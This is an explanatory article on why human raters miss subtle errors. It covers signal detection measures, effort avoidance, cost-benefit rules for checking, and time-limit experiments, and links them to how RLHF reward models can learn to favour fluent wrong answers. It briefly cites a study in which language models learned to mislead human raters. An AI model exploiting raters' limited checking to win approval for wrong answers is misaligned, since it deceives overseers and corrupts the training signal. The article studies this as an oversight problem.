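# Time pressure, limited checking and how often raters catch subtle errors

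## What raters do and how their misses are counted

A rater is anyone asked to judge the quality or correctness of a piece of work, such as a teacher who marks essays or a person who grades search results, reviews code or compares chatbot answers for an AI developer. Raters miss many errors, partly because checking may not be worth the effort. Researchers in education, medicine, software and AI have measured how many errors raters miss and what affects that number.

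A rater might have three minutes to check a chatbot's answer to a question about the original price of a jacket that costs $80 after a 20% discount. The chatbot calculates 20% of $80, adds that $16 to the $80 and answers $96. The layout is tidy and the arithmetic is right, but the answer is wrong because the shop took 20% off the original price, which was $100. The rater could find the error in seconds by taking 20% off $96, which gives $76.80 instead of $80, but a rater who only reads along can agree with every line and approve the answer.

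In real tasks, raters have to find the wrong step in more material. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave raters a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), more than most people can read in that time, so raters had to look for the relevant lines and take the rest of the argument on trust. In code, the wrong step can be a few characters long. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in the OpenAI paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, illustrate a subtle bug with a Python function that should return n separate empty lists but instead returns the same list n times. The correct and faulty results look identical when printed. The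 difference appears only when someone edits one of the lists, which in the faulty version changes all the others.

### Forms of rating

How much researchers can learn about misses depends on what they ask raters to record. The simplest record is an overall rating of one answer, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a thumbs up or down. These ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If the jacket answer gets a 4, the rater may have failed to notice the wrong step, or may have noticed it and thought it minor.

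AI developers more often ask for a choice between two answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chatbots from ratings, describes the usual format as a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for answer A, through a tie, to a strong preference for answer B. Some early projects used eight points, which leaves no room for a tie. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. Lambert also points out that the winning answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. If both answers contain the same wrong step, the rater cannot flag it by choosing between them.

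A correct-or-incorrect verdict is easier to score, since an experimenter who knows the right answer can count the wrong answers that raters approved. The experimenter still has to decide what counts as approval. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that the answer was correct, in steps of 25%, and counted anything above 50% as approval, so an unsure rater was counted as disagreeing.

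In the most informative format, raters mark each error they find. In the OpenAI study, reviewers attached comments to quoted pieces of code, so the researchers could see whether a reviewer had found a particular bug or complained about something else. But reviewers took a median of around fifty minutes per example, compared with the three minutes of the reading task.

### How a missed error becomes a rewarded one

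Chatbot developers use ratings to train their models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and raters choose between them. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score r. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard formulation, in which the predicted probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂). The logistic function, σ, converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Next, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. Only the rater's own check ties the score to the truth in this process. If raters prefer the fluent $96 answer to a clumsier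 one that reaches $100, training raises the score of the $96 answer and then makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like it. One slip among thousands of comparisons does little harm, but if raters repeatedly miss the same kind of error, the reward model can learn the pattern.

Developers also use training signals other than human ratings. In mathematics, for example, they can check the final answer automatically, and many teams use ratings from AI models. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. So the argument applies in full only to the part of training where human approval, or a model fitted to it, is the final test.

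### Hits, misses and false alarms

To count misses, an experimenter needs a gold label for each item, the verdict treated as correct in scoring. Each rater's decision then falls into one of four cells. The invented figures below are for a rater who judges 100 faulty answers and 100 sound ones.

| | Rater flags the answer | Rater passes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is faulty (100)** | 60 hits | 40 misses |
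| **Answer is sound (100)** | 20 false alarms | 80 correct passes |

The detection rate is the share of faulty answers that the rater flags, here 60%. The miss rate is the remainder, 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of *sound* answers that the rater flags, here 20%. A detection rate is nearly meaningless without a false alarm rate, because a rater who flags every answer detects 100% of the errors.

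Papers on this subject can use the same term for opposite errors. Wen and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so their "false positive rate" is how often raters judged a wrong output to be correct, which is a miss rate. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, treat rejection as the positive verdict, so a false positive in their study is the rejection of sound work, which is a false alarm. "Sensitivity" is also ambiguous. In medicine it means the detection rate, while psychologists use it for the measure described next. McAleese and colleagues compare their own trade-off to precision and recall, where recall corresponds to the detection rate and precision is the share of complaints that are true. They call a false complaint a hallucinated bug.

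### Sensitivity and criterion

Two raters can differ because one is better at seeing errors or because one flags answers more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for experiments on perception, separates these two causes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. Applied to rating, the theory describes each answer as arousing some degree of suspicion in the rater. Faulty answers arouse more on average, but the degree varies, so some faulty answers look fine and some sound ones look odd. The rater flags any answer that arouses more suspicion than a threshold, called the criterion.

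If suspicion follows a bell curve for faulty answers and another bell curve of the same width for sound ones, then two formulas recover the hidden quantities from the detection rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It measures sensitivity, and a value of 0 means that the rater cannot tell faulty from sound at all. The quantity c says where the criterion lies relative to the point at which the two curves cross. A positive c means reluctance to flag and a negative c means readiness to flag. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses this reading.)

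The rater in the table has H = 0.60 and F = 0.20, so z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −0.84. This gives d′ of about 1.10 and c of about 0.29. The rater is moderately able to tell the answers apart and leans towards passing them.

Suppose the employer complains about missed errors, and the rater starts flagging anything slightly doubtful. Detection rises to 80%, and false alarms rise to 40%. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, a paper on how people judge sentences, works through the same two rates, with 20 hits in 25 and 10 false alarms in 25, and calculates a d′ of 1.095, which is the value the rater had before. Only c has changed, from 0.29 to −0.29. A third rater could reach the same detection rate by a worse method, tossing a coin for every answer the original rater would have passed and flagging it on heads.

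| Way of rating | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Lower threshold | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Original plus coin toss | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |

A study that published only detection rates would show the same improvement, from 60% to 80%, for both lower rows. The rater has not become more discerning in either row, and the coin toss has cut d′ almost in half.

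The problem also arises in practice. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists in the 1940s sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, and that researchers eventually traced part of the disagreement to different thresholds. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low threshold and re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold. A more recent case is Bad News, an online game meant to teach players to recognise misinformation. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* warns that, with some selections of posts, a change in response bias alone could look like a benefit of the game. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a preregistered study with Indian headlines, found no significant gain in telling true headlines from fake ones and mixed evidence on whether players' thresholds moved.

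Thresholds can also shift when AI models do the checking. Chen and colleagues had five language models audit recommendations, each accompanied by an account of how it had been checked, and varied how detailed those accounts were. The models caught between 99.3% and 100% of the planted errors throughout, but the most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew longer. This result does not carry over to people, but it shows that a checker can reject many more correct recommendations without any sign of it in the detection rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

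The formulas assume that both curves have the same width, which is often doubtful and cannot be tested with plain yes-or-no verdicts. If the widths differ, d′ shifts with the criterion and no longer measures discernment alone. Graded answers can test the assumption because each step on the scale serves as a different threshold, so five confidence levels yield four pairs of H and F. The formulas also break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms and 1 to the number of items of each type, so 20 catches out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or about 98%. In a small study, this correction can noticeably change d′.

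When a rater chooses between two answers, the criterion plays no part, because the rater only has to decide which answer looks worse. Under the same assumptions, the probability that the rater decides correctly is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of d′/√2. For the rater in the table, who catches 60% of faulty answers at a 20% false alarm rate, this is about 78%. That rater would still prefer the faulty answer in roughly 22 of every 100 pairs, and in RLHF each of those choices counts in favor of the error. The 78% estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that only suspicion of error affects the choice, whereas real raters also respond to length, polish and tone.

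### Why rates from different studies do not line up

Comparing detection rates from different fields usually cannot show that, for example, code reviewers are worse at catching errors than exam graders, even when both studies report false alarms.

One reason is where the errors come from. Many experimenters plant errors so that they know what there is to find, while others collect natural errors, which the writer or the AI model made unprompted. McAleese and colleagues used both. Their planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot, because the contractors who inserted them were told to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs were easier because the sample included only bugs that a human rater had already caught. The detection rates therefore apply to errors chosen to be difficult and errors already known to be detectable,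 and neither rate estimates what share of all the errors in ordinary chatbot code a reviewer would find. Planted errors are not always hard to catch, however. Chen and colleagues planted violations of a single stated requirement and always displayed the review that exposed them, and their AI judges caught nearly all of them.

The detection rate also depends on whether it is counted per error or per item. Suppose an answer contains three errors and a rater has a 50% chance of noticing each. The detection rate is 50% per error but 87.5% per item if flagging the answer at all counts as a success, because the rater fails only by missing all three. Per-item counting also gives credit when a rater rejects a faulty answer for a reason unrelated to the fault. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by recording whether each rejection named the requirement that the recommendation violated. McAleese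 and colleagues scored each inserted bug separately.

H and F do not depend arithmetically on the share of faulty items, but most other summary measures do. If half of 1,000 answers are faulty, the rater in the table raises 400 flags, and 75% of them are right. If only 5% are faulty, the same rater raises 220 flags, and about 14% are right. Overall accuracy is then 79%, while passing every answer unread would score 95%. Raters may also adjust to the share of faulty items. Someone who has seen one bad answer in the last fifty has less reason to suspect the next, and raters may be more vigilant in an experiment where half the items are faulty than in ordinary work.

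Finally, the gold labels can be wrong. Wen and colleagues based theirs on reasonable evidence. For the reading questions they used the agreement of three to five people with no time limit, and for programs they used an average of 34 automatic tests per problem. But a program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input that nobody thought to try, and a careful rater who catches the fault is then marked wrong. If 100 of 200 answers are faulty but the gold labels identify only 90 of them, a perfect rater will appear to have a false alarm rate of 9%.

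McAleese and colleagues had an AI critic look for faults in ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of those cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had already flagged, and a confident critique may persuade a reviewer of a fault that is not there. They still suggest that agreement between two unaided raters is weak evidence that a label is correct, since both can miss the same error.

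## Why people check less than they could

The rater who approved the $96 jacket answer could have caught the error in a few seconds. Psychologists attribute skipped checks like this partly to the effort of checking and partly to a quick first impression that makes the check seem unnecessary.

In 1984 the social psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor described people as "cognitive misers" who are reluctant to put in mental effort. Social psychologists had previously tended to picture people as amateur scientists who gather evidence and test their beliefs against it. Fiske and Taylor argued that people face too much information to do that, so they take shortcuts. Taking shortcuts can be sensible, because one that usually works saves a lot of effort. Later versions of the theory allowed that people switch to careful analysis when they have a reason to.

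Dual-process theories, which Daniel Kahneman, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich did much to develop, describe what happens before anyone decides to check. They divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) illustrates the first with recognising your maths teacher as she walks into the classroom, and the second with working out the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places. You recognise the teacher whether you want to or not, but the calculation takes a method and the willingness to use it. In Evans's version, people go with the quick response unless they notice a conflict or feel unsure, and even then slow thinking may endorse it (summarised in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave, 2026). Critics find the two-way division too simple. For rating, the important point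 is that someone who reads a fluent answer has an impression of its quality before checking any of it.

### The bat-and-ball problem

Frederick built a three-question test around problems that suggest a wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. If the ball costs b dollars, then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

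Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly university students. A third got no questions right and only 17% got all three. The average score was 1.24 out of 3, so about 59% of the answers were wrong or missing. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the best-scoring location, fewer than half got full marks. People who solved the bat-and-ball problem guessed that 62% of others would too, which Frederick calls a considerable overestimate.

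Whether people solved the bat-and-ball problem depended largely on whether they tested the number that came to mind, not on the algebra. Frederick's respondents did far better on a version in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The bagel costs 12 cents, but no answer comes to mind immediately. Many who solved the bat-and-ball problem had also thought of the wrong answer first. Some had crossed out "10 cents" and written "5 cents" beside it, and nobody had done the reverse. Drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes an earlier report by Kahneman and Frederick that almost everyone they asked was initially inclined to answer 10 cents.

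People who gave the wrong answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem guessed that 92% of others would solve it, so they apparently saw nothing in it to check. The psychologist Wim De Neys argues that such people often sense that something is off but leave it unresolved. He and his colleagues found that people who gave the tempting wrong answer were less confident in it than in their answers to a similar problem without a trap. The two findings are compatible, since a person can feel a little less sure than usual and still think the question easy. But they suggest different remedies for raters. Those who notice nothing wrong need a reason to doubt their answer, while those who already have a doubt need a reason to act on it.

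### Whether mental effort is a cost in itself

Researchers had long assumed that people avoid mental effort for its own sake, but few had tested this directly. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) tested it with a card game. In their first experiment, 43 people chose between two decks 500 times. Each card showed a number. If it was blue, the player said whether it was below five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time in one deck but only 10% of the time in the other, so players using the second deck had to keep switching between the two questions. Although nobody told them about this difference, players chose the easier deck 68% of the time on average.

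Players favoured the easier deck even though the researchers had told them that the session would last an hour whatever they did, so a wish to finish sooner does not explain their choice. The 14 players who made errors at a higher rate on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time, so a wish to avoid mistakes does not explain it either. Twelve players never noticed any difference between the decks, and they also favoured the easier one.

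Another experiment in the series is closer to what raters do. Sixteen people judged whether completed subtractions were right, and half of the answers were off by one or two. They chose between two options, one that brought up problems without carrying, such as 58 − 23 = 35, and one that brought up problems with it, such as 53 − 28 = 25. Carrying added less than a second per problem, yet people chose the easier problems 73% of the time. Unlike the participants, who had to check a problem either way, a rater who can approve an answer without checking it has an even easier option.

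Small payments reduced the avoidance. In the last pair of experiments, players filled or cleared a board of coloured pieces, and sudden changes to the board sometimes made it quicker to switch goals. Unpaid players stuck with the slower goal in 43% of these cases, whereas they chose the slower goal 34% of the time at the start of a game, when they had no strategy to abandon. For players paid for each completed game, the figures were 32% and 30%, too close to count as a difference. One cent per game seemed to work as well as ten, although the one-cent group had only 14 people.

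The average preference for the easier option has held up in a much larger sample. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports that 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time, and that people with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more. But in *Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making*, only about 20% of participants made choices that tracked difficulty, while many others simply preferred one type of task. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* found that people were fairly indifferent between options of similar difficulty and cared more when the gap was wider. These results count against effort avoidance as a universal rule, but they matter less here because verifying a long argument is usually much harder than reading it.

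### Good enough answers

In 1991 the survey researcher Jon Krosnick used a similar idea to explain careless answers to questionnaires. Answering a question well can take effort, because respondents have to search their memory and combine what they find into a judgement. Some settle for an answer that seems good enough. Krosnick called this satisficing, a term he took from Herbert Simon. Respondents may cut the search short, or skip it and pick something that looks reasonable. For example, they may choose the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the question asserts, or give every item in a list the same score. Krosnick expected more satisficing when questions are hard, and less when respondents are able and motivated.

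This is probably the closest account of what paid raters do. In both surveys and paid rating, a careless answer can look exactly like a careful one, and the person collecting the answers cannot see how much thought went into them. Survey respondents who agree with whatever is asserted are like raters who approve a chatbot's claim without checking it, and respondents who give every item the same score are like raters who give a long run of 4s. Always picking the first answer does little harm in training if the developer shuffles the order, but always picking the more fluent answer creates a pattern that the reward model can learn.

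Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied how people evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. They also blurred criteria the researchers had meant to keep separate, such as correctness and relevance. But the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

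### When a check is worth its cost

The trade-off behind these accounts fits into one inequality. A rater checks an answer when

p × q × B > C

Here p is the chance that the answer contains an error, q is the chance that checking would find it, B is what the rater gains by finding it, and C is the time and effort the check takes the rater.

Suppose a proper check takes two minutes and a rater could earn 25 cents a minute on other items, so the cost of checking, C, is 50 cents. The employer pays a $4 bonus for each genuine error the rater reports, and a check finds 60% of errors. If 30% of the chatbot's answers are faulty, a check earns the rater 0.3 × 0.6 × $4 = 72 cents on average, so the rater checks. If the developer then improves the chatbot so that only 10% of its answers are faulty, a check earns only 24 cents, and the rater stops checking. Assuming the rater catches no errors by reading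 alone, the rater approves 120 of the 300 faulty answers in every 1,000 from the older chatbot, and all 100 of the faulty answers in every 1,000 from the newer one. The number of faulty answers falls by two thirds, but the number the rater approves falls by only a sixth.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a close relative of this rule for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. A correct final answer earns γ, a wrong one loses β, and solving costs λ in effort. A rational person who trusts the AI's stated confidence accepts its answer whenever

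P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person would be right. If γ + β is 10 cents and the effort is worth 1 cent, a person who would be right 80% of the time does best to accept any answer that is at least 70% likely to be right. The two rules coincide if people never replace a right answer with a wrong one. In that case P_H − P_AI is the same as p × q, with γ + β as the benefit and λ as the cost. When people do spoil some right answers, solving is worth less than the simpler rule implies.

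Some theorists who study resource rationality, the best use of a mind with limited time and energy, would call a rater efficient, not biased, for skipping a 50-cent check that is worth 24 cents to the rater. Kool and colleagues likewise point out that a simpler, less accurate strategy can be the best one after counting effort. This is a good defence of the rater, but it does not show that the arrangement suits the employer. If each approved error costs the developer $10, a loss the rater doesn't bear, checking each of the newer chatbot's answers is worth 60 cents to the developer, more than the check costs.

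The defence is also weaker for the bat-and-ball problem, where the check takes seconds. The problem there seems to be the estimate of p, the chance of an error, which a person has to make before checking. People who answered 10 cents thought that hardly anyone could get it wrong. A fluent answer can lower the perceived chance of an error without changing the actual chance, and then even a rater who follows the rule exactly will check too little. Raters who never hear about the errors they approved have little opportunity to correct the estimate.

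### Experiments with AI advice

The rule implies that people will catch more errors if checking gets easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted, which is a miss rate.

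When participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, they accepted more wrong exits in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, as one would expect if the effort of working out the route discourages checking. Other participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the error. Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. When the researchers gave the route in words instead ("left, up, right"), participants accepted more wrong exits than with the highlighted line, and about as many as with no route at all. In a further exploratory test, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

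The researchers also varied the benefit by paying 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer in the large mazes. People accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate. The highlighted line seems to have helped more than the fiftyfold increase in pay, with an estimated effect of 2.47 compared with 0.93, but the comparison is rough because the estimates come from separate statistical models. In a last study, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes, which also fits the idea that they were weighing saved effort.

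Chatbot answers are a less favourable case. A written argument is more like the list of directions than the highlighted line, because the rater has to check each step against something else. The routes in the mazes also always exposed the error, whereas the working in the jacket answer hides it because every calculation is correct.

Holstein and colleagues tried changing the pay scheme instead. They had 180 people classify 30 distorted images with AI advice, under a five-minute limit. One group earned 6 pence for every correct classification. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had chosen to solve the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The maximum payout was £1.80 in every group. The bonus limited to low-confidence images reduced overreliance and improved the final decisions.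 The bonus available on every image led some participants to game the scheme by working alone for the extra money, at the expense of accuracy. An employer who pays for signs of effort may therefore not get more accurate work.

Shaw and Nave also used Frederick's test, in three experiments with 1,372 people who could consult a chatbot. The chatbot was secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others, and people consulted it on more than half of them. In the first experiment, compared with having no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors, so an outside answer may remove the faint doubt that De Neys observed. The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added payment and feedback on each question. Both changes affected overall performance,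 but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also found that money had only a partial effect. When correct answers earned money, participants asked for AI advice less often and got more answers right. But when advice was available, they almost never admitted that they did not know, whether or not correct answers earned money.

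### More time and better pay

These views differ on how much it would help to give raters more time. On the cost-benefit rule, extra minutes help a rater whose deadline was too short for a proper check. They do little for one who can move on to the next paid item, because every minute of checking still takes time from paid work. Dual-process theorists would say that more time doesn't help a rater who sees nothing to check. The instructions for Frederick's test mentioned no time limit, and most answers were still wrong. If De Neys is right, many raters already have a faint doubt, and more time should help most on the items where they feel it. An employer could also ask raters to report that doubt on a five-step confidence scale like the one Wen and colleagues used, since a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record it.

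Better pay could mean a higher flat rate or pay for accuracy. A higher flat rate leaves B unchanged, though raters may take more care over a job they are afraid to lose. Pay for accuracy raises B, so the rule predicts more checking, mostly by raters who were already close to the threshold. It cannot help where q is near zero, because a rater who would not recognise the error gains nothing by looking for it. The miser and dual-process accounts also suggest that the improvement would be only partial, since a rater who feels sure of an answer will not expect to earn a bonus by checking it. The results with faulty chatbots fit that expectation. Resource-rational theorists would expect raters to put any extra effort where it is most useful, into answers that look doubtful and claims that are quick to verify, so the detection of subtle errors in polished answers would improve last.

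## Search judges under time limits

An employer can test whether raters need more time by changing the time limit. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, did this with online workers who judged whether documents answered a search query. Search engine developers need such judgements to compare how well engines find relevant documents. To the researchers' surprise, time limits improved the judgements, which were best at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

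*Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena's doctoral thesis, describes the four experiments behind this result. Workers in the United States and India read a topic description, such as one about carbon monoxide poisoning, and then rated news articles on a four-step scale from not relevant to highly relevant. The gold labels came from six master's students in information studies who had rated the same articles earlier. Maddalena measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when workers match the gold labels only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always match. If the four levels are equally common, a kappa of 0.5 means workers chose the right level about 63% of the time.

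The first experiment had no time limit. The median judgement took about 13 seconds, and longer articles did not take longer to judge, so most workers were probably looking for signs of the topic rather than reading to the end. Judgements that took between 5 and 25 seconds agreed best with the gold labels. This result alone is weak evidence about the effect of time limits, because the slowest workers may also have been doing something else.

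In the second experiment, articles disappeared after 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds. American workers reached kappas of 0.43, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.39 respectively. The low figure at 30 seconds may only reflect a lack of practice, because everyone saw the 30-second articles first and people tend to do worse on the first articles of a new topic. The third experiment reused the articles from the first and avoided this problem by giving each worker the same limit throughout. A 15-second limit did not lower average kappa and raised it very little. Average kappa was 0.50 with 15 seconds and 0.48 with 30, compared with 0.50 for Americans and 0.47 for Indians who had no limit.

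The clearest gain came in the fourth experiment, where the researchers divided 150 seconds of paid time per article in ten ways, from 25 workers with 6 seconds each to three workers with 50. Among Americans, kappa was 0.54 with 25 workers at 6 seconds, 0.61 with five workers at 30 seconds, and 0.48 with three workers at 50 seconds. The exact peak is uncertain, since kappa was only 0.54 at both 25 and 37.5 seconds. Part of the drop at 50 seconds comes from having fewer workers to outvote a mistake. When the researchers counted three workers at every limit, agreement rose until about 30 seconds and then levelled off.

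Maddalena suggests that too much time invites distraction and attracts lazy workers. But the fourth experiment also differed from the others in making workers wait until the time was up before they answered. This minimum time may explain more of the gain. A worker who has to wait 30 seconds anyway loses nothing by reading, so the burden of checking, C in the earlier rule, falls almost to zero. None of the experiments tested a minimum on its own.

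### What an accuracy score can hide

Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, repeated the test in a laboratory. Forty-eight people each judged 120 news articles, half of them relevant, with a limit of 15, 30 or 60 seconds per article. Some articles appeared in full and others as one-paragraph excerpts.

| Time limit | Average time used | Accuracy | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted | d′ |
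|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 70% | 68% | 30% | 1.12 |
| 30 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 70% | 64% | 26% | 1.19 |
| 60 seconds | 17.0 seconds | 72% | 64% | 23% | 1.29 |

In Rahbariasl's thesis experiment, people accepted 30% of the irrelevant articles with a 15-second limit and 23% with a 60-second limit, a difference far too large to put down to chance. If an irrelevant article counts as a faulty item, the shorter limit raised the miss rate by about a third. Accuracy hardly changed because hurried people also accepted slightly more of the relevant articles, and Rahbariasl concluded that time limits have little effect on quality. *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), the published version with 60 participants, reports the same conclusion.

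Hurried people were therefore more willing to accept an article. Rahbariasl concludes the opposite, but calculates the criterion without the minus sign and then interprets it as if the sign were there. Sensitivity (d′) also seemed to fall under the shorter limits, though that trend was not statistically significant.

People given a full minute used only 17 seconds on average, so the experiment doesn't show what a full minute of reading would have achieved. People judged excerpts faster than full articles (10.6 seconds versus 14.9) and no less accurately (72% versus 70%). A computer program had picked the paragraph most likely to be relevant, which helps someone looking for a match but would not help someone looking for an error in another paragraph.

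### A model of quick decisions

People are less accurate when they decide faster, an effect psychologists call the speed-accuracy tradeoff. *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* notes that researchers have found it in monkeys, rodents and insects as well as people. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person adds up noisy evidence until the total is large enough to decide.

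The running total starts at zero and moves on average at a rate v towards the correct answer, while noise of size s pushes it up and down. The person gives the correct answer if the total reaches +a first and the wrong one if it reaches −a first. For a person with no initial leaning,

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* gives the same two results in a slightly different notation.

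A cautious person sets a wide boundary, and a hurried one sets a narrow boundary that noise can easily cross on the wrong side. With v = s = 1, a boundary of a = 1 gives about 88% accuracy in an average of 0.76 units of time. Cutting a to 0.5 lowers accuracy to 73% and time to 0.23. Doubling a to 2 raises accuracy to 98% but takes 1.93 units, so each further gain in accuracy takes more time than the last. This is one reason a moderate limit can be harmless. Most of the search judges had decided well before 30 seconds, and a limit only affects decisions that are still open when time runs out.

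Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, if response times are ignored, the model gives the same choice probabilities as the standard reward model formula used in RLHF. The gap between the scores of two answers corresponds to 2va/s², so a rater who hurries and halves a also halves the gap, from two points to one in the example. A reward model trained only on choices can produce the same small gap whether the rater was rushed or saw little difference between the answers.

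Echenique and colleagues propose recording response times, which the standard preference datasets do not yet include. They treat a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference, which helps them estimate the average preference of raters who disagree. This assumption could do harm when errors are subtle. A rater who immediately chooses the tidy $96 answer to the jacket question, without checking it, would count as strongly preferring it.

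The formula for accuracy also works when v is negative, meaning that the person's evidence favours the wrong answer. With v = −1, the chance of answering correctly is 27% at a = 0.5 and 12% at a = 1. The layout and correct arithmetic of the $96 answer could have this effect on a rater who only rereads it. More time helps only if the rater uses it to get better evidence, for example by taking 20% off $96.

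*Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes that researchers mostly use the model for very fast choices between two options. Some have also applied it to tasks that take several seconds. Even for fast choices, *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects* reports patterns that a change of boundary alone cannot explain.

### Ten images a second

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) accepted that hurried workers make mistakes and tried to correct the mistakes afterwards. They showed workers a stream of images at a tenth of a second each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw, say, a dog. In the instructions, they told workers to expect some misses.

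People take about 0.4 seconds to react, so several more images go by before a worker presses the key. The researchers showed each worker the images in a different random order. Their software spread the credit for each keypress over the images shown shortly before it, then added up the credit from all workers. An image that preceded one worker's keypress by chance got little total credit, so an image with high total credit probably showed a dog.

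Across three kinds of image, 97% of those that the system labelled as matches using five hurried workers were correct. Three workers going at their own pace were equally precise, but the system took about a tenth of the working time. It found 81% of the matches, compared with 96% for the slower method. With ten hurried workers, it found 96% and was still about five times faster. The method also worked for a task close to search judging, in which workers saw short articles, averaging 105 words, for two seconds each and reacted to those on a given topic. Precision was 95%, compared with 96% for self-paced workers, who took about 14 seconds per article. However, the hurried workers found 81% of the matching articles, while the self-paced workers found 94%.

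This kind of correction relies on different workers missing different images. Of the matching images that the system missed, 72% were unusual examples of their type. Krishna and colleagues warn that a collection of dog pictures made this way could contain too few rare breeds. If most workers miss an unusual image for the same reason, hiring more of them does not help much.

The method did far worse when the researchers asked workers to react to images without a dog. At a tenth of a second per image, it found only 31% of them, compared with 94% when workers looked for dogs. It reached 90% only when the researchers slowed the stream to half a second per image. Their explanation is that a dog catches the eye, while confirming there is no dog requires scanning the whole picture.

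### Checking one claim at a time

A rater who has to confirm that an answer contains no errors is in much the same position. The rater can see in seconds whether the answer is on topic and well organised, but has to look up a date to know whether it is correct.

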